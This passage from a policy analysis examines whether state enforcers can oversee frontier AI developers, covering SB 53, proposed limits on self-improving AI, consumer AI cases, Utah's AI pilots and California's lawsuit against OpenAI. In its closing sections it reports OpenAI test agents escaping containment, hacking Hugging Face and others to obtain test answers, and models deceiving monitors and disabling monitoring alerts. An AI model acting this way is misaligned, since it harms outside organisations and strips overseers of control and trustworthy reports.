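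Developers face a version of this problem too. According to the same post, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested that model, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tools that measure its capabilities. A state that used a developer's model to review that developer's reports would run a similar risk, which it could reduce by using another company's model.

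An office could test an AI model before relying on it by giving it risk reports that experts had already reviewed and comparing its criticisms with theirs. The office would need enough expert reviews to make the comparison fair, and the experts might disagree. Without such a test, an attorney general has little reason to trust a model's opinion on whether an evaluation supports its conclusion. The office could reasonably have a model list possible weaknesses in a report, then pay an expert to decide which are real.

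### If the state sets limits

This assumes that the state mainly requires disclosure. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for avoiding rigid technical requirements and pre-release approvals, which leaves developers room to experiment. Without those rules, the state also doesn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Bonta now wants to go further, and on December 7, 2026, he and state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* described the bill as "speed limits." The bill addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, though Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* presents it as a consumer measure.

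According to Focal News, the bill would limit the share of computing power a company could devote to this work and require companies to wait before using a new model internally to train others. Companies would publish monthly reports on how much computing power goes to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. OES would review and adjust both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, without naming them, and that the cost of the evaluations was still undetermined.

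A second account, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), differs in reporting that OES could impose limits only after certain official findings, including that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. Under this version, the state would have to reach a difficult scientific conclusion before it could act.

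Limits would make some of the attorney general's cases easier. If the waiting period were 60 days and a company's logs showed that it began using a new model after 30, a lawyer could prove the violation with two dates, without arguing about what a framework meant or whether a statement was misleading.

The cap on computing power would be harder to enforce. Under a 20% cap, for example, a company might use 12% of its computing power for AI agents that do research on new models and another 15% to train a coding assistant, which it sells to customers and also gives to its own researchers. If the assistant counts as self-improvement, the company's share is 27% and it has broken the law; otherwise its share is 12%. To classify each project, an evaluator would have to understand how the company trains its models, and the company would have a strong incentive to describe its projects in ways that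 keep it under the cap.

OES would have the hardest job under this bill, because it would have to set the cap on how much of its computing power a company can use for self-improvement work. No settled method exists for estimating how much the danger would fall if a company cut that share from 30% to 20%. A developer that thought the cap too low could challenge it in court, and the state would have to defend it with evidence. The state can avoid such disputes under SB 53 by holding each company to the company's own rules.

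Jerry McNerney, who had earlier proposed building AI expertise in the attorney general's office, introduced related bills on the same day. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package includes safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. With a moratorium, OES would not have to choose a percentage, but someone would still have to decide which work the moratorium covered. Officials would also need technical knowledge to tell whether a shutdown plan would work.

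OES would also need enough staff to review the companies' risk disclosures four times a year. The Institute for Security and Technology raised the same staffing concern about OpenAI's proposal for federal evaluations.

If OES lacked its own experts, it would probably have to ask the companies what the limits should be. They may give good advice, but they also have their own interests. In August, OpenAI said that California's law should go further, although it had lobbied against the law a year earlier. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. An agency setting limits every quarter would need staff who could tell when a company's technical advice also suited its business.

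## How much technical capacity the consumer AI laws have built

A state office can transfer to frontier oversight only the technical capacity it already has. State enforcers often announce that they are hiring technologists but rarely publish how many they hired or how much they spend on them. Their cases give a better idea of what they can do, as does an outside audit of enforcement in New York City.

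### Technologists hired for privacy cases

Bloomberg Government reported that at least six states (California, Texas, Oregon, Connecticut, Minnesota and Delaware) were hiring technical experts for privacy enforcement in June 2025. Some had set aside money for this, while others were using budgets already stretched by other lawsuits. The article gives no headcounts.

Of the six, only California now has a frontier AI law. New York is probably better equipped than its absence from the list suggests, because its attorney general has employed data scientists in a research and analytics department for years.

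Two cases the California Privacy Protection Agency settled in 2025 illustrate the work. Todd Snyder, the clothing company, agreed to pay about $345,000, partly because for 40 days a fault on its website had kept customers from opting out of the sale of their data. Honda agreed to pay about $632,000, partly because it demanded more personal information than it needed from customers who wanted to opt out. An investigator can find a fault like Todd Snyder's by visiting the website, opting out, and recording whether the browser still sends data to advertisers.

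Investigators who test opt-out buttons learn to compare what a system does with what the company says it does, which is a useful habit in a frontier case. But a model's safeguards may fail only rarely, unlike a broken opt-out button, which fails every time, so an investigator learns very little about them from one visit.

Technologists also help lawyers make better requests of companies. Kirsten Hilton of the Oregon Department of Justice told Bloomberg Government that an expert can help enforcers work out whether a company could technically do what they are asking. This help should also be useful in overseeing frontier developers. A lawyer who asks a developer for "all safety testing" may get millions of log files, or a long dispute over what the phrase means. An engineer could help the lawyer ask for every attempt at a named test on a particular version of a model.

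The April 2025 agreement to share staff on privacy cases could bring technical help to offices that have hired no technical staff. Its members are the California privacy agency and the attorneys general of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, New Jersey and Oregon. Four of those seven states were on Bloomberg Government's hiring list. However, sharing staff can't provide a skill that no member has, and the members recruited their technical staff for privacy cases.

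The privacy agency has fairly dependable funding. When California voters created it in 2020, they guaranteed it $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation. That is close to the budget of the federal center that evaluates frontier models. But the agency has to use that money to police tens of thousands of businesses, and SB 53 gives it no role.

### California's AI oversight program

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has started a program broader than privacy enforcement. In a February 2026 interview for Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), he said the office was "beefing up" its in-house expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program."

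Bonta's examples were consumer cases. In January the office had ordered Elon Musk's company xAI to stop its chatbot, Grok, from producing sexual images of people without their consent, some of them possibly minors. Bonta also called it unacceptable for chatbots to have sexually explicit conversations with young people or tell them how to commit suicide. The office had helped oversee OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 and told the company that California has an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products.

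Bonta did not give Reuters a staff number or a budget for the program. The legislature was still considering a bill that would require such a program, so it seems to have depended on Bonta's own priorities, and a successor could have dropped it. The announcement is so far better evidence that Bonta intends to build technical capacity than that his office has it, though the people the program employs may turn out to be very good.

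### The Earnest lending case

A small team at a consumer office can also do a good deal of technical work. In July 2025 Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used AI models to help decide who got a loan and at what interest rate. Her office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) credits two lawyers, a paralegal and an investigator with handling the matter. It mentions no technologist, although the office may have consulted one.

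The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes how the refinancing model worked. Earnest's staff chose the variables and their weights by hand to predict which borrowers would default. One variable was the cohort default rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. If two applicants had the same income, debts and credit history, the one whose college had a higher default rate would get a lower score and could pay a higher interest rate. According to the state, the variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones.

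The state also alleged that until 2023 Earnest automatically rejected applicants who lacked at least a green card, without considering whether they could repay. It further alleged that Earnest gave some rejected applicants the wrong explanation, because employees had to pick a reason from a drop-down menu and chose another when the real one was missing. Earnest denied all the allegations and denied breaking any law.

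To make these claims, the office had to find out which inputs the model used, how it scored them and when. It then had to compare how often the variable hurt applicants of different races. Lenders generally may not ask student loan applicants about their race, so analysts usually estimate it from surnames and addresses. The settlement does not describe the method Massachusetts used. The work required real statistical analysis, but the office did not have to attack the model or find out what an expert could do with it. A lawyer could read a list of Earnest's variables and ask why each was there, but a frontier model has no such list because its behavior depends on a vast number of weights that nobody chose individually.

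Much of the other evidence would have been familiar to any consumer lawyer. In internal messages, Earnest's staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments. Company policy also required someone to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met the fair-lending policy, but according to the state, the officer never received a written certification.

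This last allegation is the best evidence in the consumer record that capacity can transfer. To prove that a developer had departed from its frontier AI framework, an attorney general would look for the same kind of gap, a written procedure with no records showing that anyone followed it. The rest of the case transfers less well, because Massachusetts could also treat Earnest's failure to test its models for discrimination as an unfair practice. Under the frontier laws, a state would usually have to show that the developer's own framework had promised the missing test.

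The settlement will give the office more technical material. Earnest must test its lending models every year and keep an inventory of them that records the training data, the parameters, the dates of use and the test results. It must also send the office an initial compliance report, followed by annual reports for three years, and hand over raw data on request. The office will learn a lot about lending models if its staff read this material closely, but otherwise the settlement will have built technical capacity only at Earnest.

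The settlement also came late, nearly eight years after Earnest stopped using the cohort default rate in its refinancing model in September 2017. The state still had reason to act, since other practices went on much longer and some borrowers may have been paying higher rates for years. But enforcement at that pace would be far too slow for frontier models.

### Impact assessments that nobody has reviewed at scale

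Reviewing impact assessments would prepare a state office to oversee frontier developers better than a single lawsuit would. In an impact assessment, a company describes an AI system's purpose, data and risks. The reviewer has to judge whether the company has been candid and whether its evidence supports its conclusions, much as with a frontier developer's risk disclosure. An office that had read hundreds of assessments would have learned to recognize evasive writing.

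Colorado was supposed to be the first state to get this experience across many industries. Its AI Act, signed in May 2024, required companies that used AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, to assess their systems every year. The legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 2026. After a federal lawsuit challenged the law, Attorney General Phil Weiser said he would not enforce it that summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

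Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by xAI delays it. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when software has influenced a decision about them, and gives those people some rights to correct errors and ask for human review. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* lists what the legislature removed: the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, the risk management programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general.

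The assessments that Colorado's attorney general could have demanded under the AI Act never came due. The attorney general's office keeps sole authority to enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The office will gain experience with notices and appeals, which involve much less technical analysis than the assessments would have.

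Many state privacy laws require companies to assess risky uses of personal data, including some kinds of automated profiling, and let the attorney general ask for copies. No state appears to have reviewed these assessments at scale. An attorney general who asks for one during an investigation learns about only one company and may never publish the findings.

California will probably come closest. Under rules that took effect in January 2026, businesses must assess several risky uses of personal data, including automated technology for significant decisions about people. They have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that were already under way, and must send their first submissions to the privacy agency by April 1, 2028, more than two years after SB 53 took effect.

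Even then, the agency won't automatically receive the assessments. Each business will send basic facts, such as how many assessments it did and what kinds of personal information they covered, and an executive will attest to them under penalty of perjury. The agency or the attorney general can then demand the full assessments, which the business must supply within 30 days. Staff will therefore have to choose which ones to read. If 10,000 businesses each reported one assessment, reading them all for just an hour each would occupy five people for a year.

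The agency may become good at spotting superficial assessments, and what it learns could help whoever reads frontier developers' disclosures. But it does not have that experience yet, and it has no role in enforcing SB 53.

### New York City's audit of its own enforcer

New York City has gone further than any state in requiring companies to publish technical assessments of AI, and an outside body has checked how well the city enforced the rule. Since July 2023, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer must hire an independent auditor every year to test the software for bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. The department can seek up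 to $1,500 per violation per day.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the method in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials at three city agencies, read the department's procedures, and called the city's 311 hotline posing as people with complaints. They also re-examined 32 companies that the department had found in publications from Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union and had already reviewed.

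The department had found one problem among the 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. A full investigation might not have confirmed all 17, but even if it confirmed only half, the department would have missed most of the actual violations.

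Some of this should have been easy. Anyone can check whether a company has posted a summary, and a careful reader can often tell whether an auditor had ties to its client. The department had also written an enforcement workbook for these reviews and could have consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. DLA Piper reports that the department did not use the workbook or consult the office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

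Complaints did not make up for the weak reviews. The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but it received very few and had not looked into why. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls never reached the department. Operators often sent callers to other agencies, and they told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The law also gives employers room to decide that it does not apply to them. It covers only software that largely replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, and the employer is the first to decide whether its software does. *Null Compliance* (2024) warned policymakers about leaving this much discretion to the companies they regulate. Students checked 391 employers for the study and found only 18 that had posted an audit. Outsiders could not tell which of the other employers were breaking the law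 and which had no software that it covered.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than follow up on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the city's technologists and ask for demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations itself, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had flagged.

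This record suggests that disclosure laws are not easy for consumer offices to enforce. The department mostly failed at careful reading, the task that required the least new expertise. It also didn't use the expertise of a neighboring agency, which should worry states that have put their technologists and prosecutors in different offices.

The comparison is limited because the department is a city agency with many other laws to enforce, and it had to watch a very large number of employers. The frontier laws cover far fewer companies, and their numerical thresholds make it much harder for a developer to claim that the law does not apply. Outside groups such as the Midas Project also read what these companies publish. An attorney general could assign one person to read every frontier disclosure and follow up every public accusation. The New York City audit is a reason to make that assignment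 explicit, since public complaints will reveal even less about frontier models than they did about hiring software.

### Utah's office and the Doctronic agreement

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy inside the Department of Commerce in 2024. Unlike the consumer enforcement offices in other states, it was created to study AI, recommend laws and supervise companies that want to test uses of AI that existing rules would prevent. Its director, Zach Boyd, is a mathematician at Brigham Young University.

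The office does not appear to publish its staff size, and it gets much of its expertise from outside. Boyd told Government Technology (*Utah AI Policy Office Director*) that getting advice had been "shockingly easy", which saved the state the cost of hiring outside experts. For medical products the office consults practicing doctors, a network of clinical advisers and the state's licensing boards. It now also plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds.

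The main tool of Utah's AI policy office is the regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that lets a company use an AI product for a limited time when a state rule would otherwise prevent it. The head of the agency that enforces the rule must also sign, and the company must still obey every law that the agreement does not mention. In return, the company accepts limits, safeguards, regular reports and audits. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) lets the office end an agreement at any time and for any reason.

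A company starts with a proposal of two to ten pages. If the office is interested, the company writes a longer one, typically 20 to 50 pages, explaining how the product works, what could go wrong and how the company would respond. Outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience then examine it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the company must also provide a demonstration or test version of the product, which office staff can red-team (deliberately try to make fail). If the product uses generative AI, the company must submit the list of cases from its own red-teaming.

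The best-known agreement is with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. National Law Review's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* (2026) describes a 24-page document covering 192 medications. Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to take enforcement action as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

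A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity and shows that a doctor prescribed the drug. The system then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug still works. It can approve a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or pass the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

Doctronic has to earn more independence in three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, the system sends renewals to the pharmacy itself and a doctor reviews them soon afterward. In the third, doctors check only a random sample.

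The office has already corrected the rule for leaving the first phase. At first, Doctronic needed 250 prescriptions in total. Common drugs could have supplied nearly all of them, so the system might have moved on after renewing only two or three prescriptions for a riskier, rarer drug. Each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before the office will consider moving it to the second phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

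The new rule is much better, but 250 is still a small number. If doctors agreed with the system on all 250 renewals in a group, the true rate of disagreement could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or 120 in 10,000 renewals. The later reviews matter because doctors may find problems that did not appear in the first 250 cases.

The office also expects companies to report how often doctors disagree with the AI and how often doctors disagree with each other. The first rate is hard to interpret without the second. If two doctors would disagree on 4% of renewals, a 4% rate of disagreement with the AI does not show that the AI is worse than a doctor.

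### The medical board's objection and the 2026 amendments

Despite these safeguards, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in April 2026 to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before the pilot began. They added that the board's role was advisory and suggested that its members should have raised the matter in a public meeting.

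The officials had a fair point about the risk at that stage. But the episode is awkward for an office that relies on outside experts, because most of the state's official medical advisers thought the office had moved too fast. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals.

The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), which took effect on May 6, expanded the program. It lets the office extend a one-year agreement twice instead of once. It also creates a second kind of contract, the joint interpretation agreement, in which the state clarifies how an existing law applies to a company's AI without waiving that law. Agreements must now state what companies have to report for the office's audits, but the bill provided no new money.

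The office's workload has grown anyway. In October it approved three more health pilots, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). In November it published a draft bill on clinical AI for the 2027 session. The draft would sort systems by what they do before a clinician makes a decision, and would define what counts as a meaningful review (Nonalgorithmic, 2026, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*).

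### Whether supervising a pilot resembles reviewing a frontier disclosure

In both jobs, officials have to decide whether to believe a company's description of its system's risks and safeguards, but Utah's officials have much more information to base that decision on.

| | Utah pilot | Frontier disclosure in California |
|---|---|---|
| Why the company cooperates | It wants relief from a state rule | The law requires it to |
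| What officials can examine | A detailed proposal, the product, the company's test cases and monthly data | Published documents, incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk |
| How they can check a result | Ask doctors whether they would have done the same | Often only by repeating or redesigning a difficult test |
| What the system does | One narrow task | Almost anything a user asks |
| What they can do if worried | End the agreement | Investigate, then sue for a fine |

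A pilot is more like a temporary license than a disclosure requirement. The office negotiates safety benchmarks with the company before anyone uses the product, whereas a frontier developer sets its own. In Utah's acne-treatment pilot, the company must report a severe injury or critical system failure to regulators within 24 hours, and doctors then resume reviewing every prescription. SB 53 gives developers much longer to report most critical safety incidents and does not require them to pause anything.

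Utah's staff still practice some skills that frontier oversight needs. They read long technical proposals, find reviewers, negotiate measurable conditions and notice when a benchmark is badly designed, as they did with the 250 prescriptions. Those who red-team a medical chatbot learn how a product can pass ordinary tests and fail unusual ones. Few state employees elsewhere seem to have had this practice.

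Their medical knowledge and their method of checking answers would help much less. Thousands of doctors can judge whether a blood pressure prescription was reasonable, and some will do it unpaid, but far fewer people can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen would help an attacker. Reviewers also can't test safeguards by waiting for 250 real attacks and counting how many the safeguards stopped.

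Utah's experience would be more useful to California if California adopted the Government Operations Agency's recommendations. California officials would then have to write benchmarks, approve testers and decide when a developer could move to the next stage. Utah has tried all of these on a small scale with less dangerous products.

Utah also came fairly close to overseeing frontier developers. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, sponsored HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. According to KSL's *The trust factor*, the bill would have required companies with frontier models to publish child protection plans and protect whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $3 million. The bill was separate from the office's own program. The White House told Utah senators in February that it opposed the bill, and the legislature adjourned in March without passing it. Utah's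 office therefore has practice testing AI products before their release, but no state law requires frontier developers to show it anything.

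## What California's suit against OpenAI shows

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that at least eight states were already suing the company. Those suits concern what ChatGPT tells its users, while Bonta's concerns experimental models in an internal test. His suit is therefore the most direct trial so far of whether a consumer office can oversee a frontier developer.

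### From the attack to the lawsuit

OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to the test. The agents reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on the other models, datasets and applications its customers use. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and announced the incident on July 21.

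In August, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, demanding that it preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could show it could run them safely (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). They argued that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. None of the 15 states has a frontier AI law, so their attorneys general had little else in state law to cite.

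A letter cannot force a company to stop testing, and few consumer offices could judge whether OpenAI had made its tests safe. Pennsylvania's announcement also described the experimental model as "released" in July, when it was running in an internal test. The error is small, but the frontier laws treat released and internal models differently.

Bonta did not sign the letter. He announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state says OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing his investigation (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged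 constructively with the office. Some of the redactions may protect the organizations whose systems the agents entered.

The office sued 47 days after serving the subpoena and less than four months after OpenAI announced the incident. The states investigated Meta for nearly two years before suing. Bonta's lawyers could move faster partly because OpenAI and Hugging Face had already publicly described much of what happened. The lawsuit gives them another way to get the missing records, since they can now demand documents and question employees under a judge's supervision.

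### Unfair competition and public nuisance

The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office rests on two laws that are not specific to AI. The first, California's Unfair Competition Law, bans unfair business practices as well as unlawful and deceptive ones.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He says that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. This is the ordinary consumer claim that a company did not do what it said. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also objects to the conduct itself, OpenAI's failure to stop its agents from hacking.

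The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the company and the foundation that controls it. If the judge counted each of some 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be about $400,000. Counting misleading statements instead could produce a far larger sum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of deceptive communications in its pelvic mesh marketing. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, but those profits may be hard to calculate for tests that earned nothing directly.

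Public nuisance, a much older idea, covers conduct that substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right that a whole community shares, such as the use of a public road. A court can order the person responsible to abate the nuisance, which means removing it or making it harmless.

OpenAI can reply that an intrusion into one company's servers, reaching five datasets, did not harm a community. The state relies instead on possible future harm. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reported that the state fears agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks. A judge would have to decide how real that danger is, which is close to the question about catastrophic risk that SB 53 mostly lets enforcers avoid.

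California precedents on nuisance could help either side. When local governments sued companies that had sold lead paint, the courts required proof that the companies knew of the danger at the time they promoted the paint for homes. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI acted "knowingly" fits that test. In 2021, however, an Orange County judge rejected a nuisance claim against opioid makers because local governments had not shown that misleading marketing led to improper prescriptions. Causation should be easier to prove in the OpenAI case, since the company admits that its agents attacked Hugging Face.

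The lead paint case began in 2000 and ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. If an order against OpenAI took even a quarter as long, it would come too late to govern the models the company is testing now, unless a judge granted a temporary order first.

No court appears to have ruled on Bonta's claims. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that he explained the suit in his newsletter on November 22, six days after filing it. In California, a defendant normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. OpenAI will probably argue first that, even if the allegations are true, it broke neither law. That dispute would test whether consumer lawyers can apply older statutes to an escaped AI agent, but not whether they understand AI.

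### Why Bonta may have avoided SB 53

Bonta does not appear to have sued directly under SB 53, although the law had been in force for more than ten months. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance provision of the Civil Code. Neither its introduction nor the reports by Boone, Xinhua and Barmann mention SB 53. When the same office sued the streaming service Sling TV over customers' privacy, the caption of its *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2025) cited the specialized privacy statute alongside the Unfair Competition Law.

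SB 53 could still have an indirect role. Smalley described the suit as alleging both unlawful and unfair practices, and an "unlawful" claim must be based on a violation of some other law. That law could be SB 53, but it could also be the nuisance provision.

The duty to report incidents fits this case badly. Developers must report a loss of control only if someone is hurt, and nobody has reported an injury from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may therefore have lost control of its agents more than 80 times without having to report any of those incidents on that ground. To show that OpenAI had a duty to report, the state would probably have to argue instead that a model had deceived the company.

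Bonta has some evidence of deception. He alleges that OpenAI's models hide their misbehavior and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. He cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. To make this an SB 53 case, his lawyers would need an expert to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

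A claim that OpenAI broke its own frontier AI framework might have fit better. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its "internal policies," which sounds much like the violation SB 53 penalizes. But an internal rule about who may connect a test machine to the internet may not be in the published framework. If the subpoena produced as little as Bonta alleges, his lawyers may not know which rules OpenAI broke or whether the framework contained them.

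The Unfair Competition Law also lets Bonta avoid SB 53's good-faith defense, challenge a broader range of safety claims and ask for an order that changes how OpenAI runs its tests. He could still try to add an SB 53 claim later if the company's records support one.

The new frontier law seems to have added little to the attorney general's powers in this case. If California widened its definition of a critical safety incident, as Newsom has asked officials to consider, a future attorney general might not need to argue that a software test is a public nuisance.

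### The lawyers behind the complaint

The complaint lists eight lawyers below Bonta. It does not name their section, but the senior lawyers come from consumer protection and privacy work. Nicklas Akers, the most senior of the eight, has long led the office's Consumer Protection Section and also signed its 2023 suit against Meta. Stacey Schesser, one of two supervising lawyers, has run the privacy unit, which brought California's first case under its consumer privacy law, against the cosmetics retailer Sephora.

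Even the complaint's title comes from their usual work. It is the same as the title of the Sling TV complaint, except for the added word "Abatement," which reflects the nuisance claim.

This is good evidence that legal staff can move from consumer cases to a frontier case. The complaint's introduction explains AI agents and isolated test environments accurately and plainly, and it does not confuse the experimental models with products that OpenAI sells. Outside experts or the technical staff Bonta had planned to hire may have helped without being named, because a complaint lists only lawyers.

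### What OpenAI's own statements can prove

California will have to prove the disputed allegations in its complaint. It can prove some with statements OpenAI has already made, while others will depend on experts.

| Allegation | Evidence so far | What the state still needs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Accounts from both companies | Very little |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | What OpenAI told the attorney general's office | Dates, and what OpenAI counted |
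| OpenAI misled the public about its oversight | Its assurances and its late discovery of the attack | Records of who or what was watching |
| OpenAI broke its own policies | Asserted without details in the introduction | The policies and the test logs |
| OpenAI could have foreseen the attack | Its past warnings and the signs it allegedly missed | An expert on what those signs meant at the time |
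| The test environment was inadequate | The escape itself | An expert on what a safe one required |

The most useful new fact is that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua. The office could get the larger number with ordinary investigative powers, and any judge can understand the gap.

OpenAI may have an innocent explanation, because the two figures might cover different kinds of incidents. One could include a brief escape within the company's own network, for example, while the other includes only intrusions into outside systems. Even if both cover the same kinds of incidents, the state would have to show that OpenAI implied its public list was complete, or that the omissions made its other statements misleading.

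The other incidents Bonta cites make it harder to dismiss the July attack as a single accident. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reported that they involved the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites and RubyGems, which distributes software code. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents got into their systems. The dates will matter because, if OpenAI knew of several escapes before July and kept using the same environment, a lawyer could show that it ignored a known problem without having to explain how any of the escapes worked.

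The claim about oversight also depends mainly on records. A company can truthfully say that it monitors its tests and still miss an attack, but "constant oversight" is harder to reconcile with an attack that lasted more than two days and that OpenAI learned about from the victim. Bonta's lawyers would want the exact wording of each assurance, the alerts from the monitoring systems and the names of the people who received them. They would not need an expert to explain why it matters if nobody looked at the alerts.

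Bonta took much of this material from reports that OpenAI chose to publish, which could make other developers more guarded. But his case against OpenAI also includes its alleged silence about dozens of incidents.

### Whether the safeguards were adequate

Bonta told reporters that for a car or a toy "the law is simple," because companies may not build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards. Deciding which safeguards are proper is harder. As with a data breach, the escape alone does not prove that OpenAI was careless. The state would have to show what a reasonable developer would have done in July 2026 with models as capable as these.

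OpenAI's past warnings partly support the state's case. Bonta notes that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly ten years, and he quotes current and former employees who fear a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term." These statements show that people at OpenAI foresaw the general danger, but not that anyone should have foreseen these agents escaping this environment. Whether someone should have depends on how the designers had isolated the environment and what earlier tests had revealed.

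The state may not be able to rely much on the improvements OpenAI made after the attack. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) quotes the company's August statement that it was creating more isolated test environments and restricting internet access. California's rules of evidence generally do not let a plaintiff use later repairs to prove that a defendant was at fault, for example by arguing that it should have made them sooner. The rule exists partly so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. The state can still use the repairs for other purposes, such as showing that a safer setup was possible if OpenAI denies it.

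OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out" the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from its instructions.

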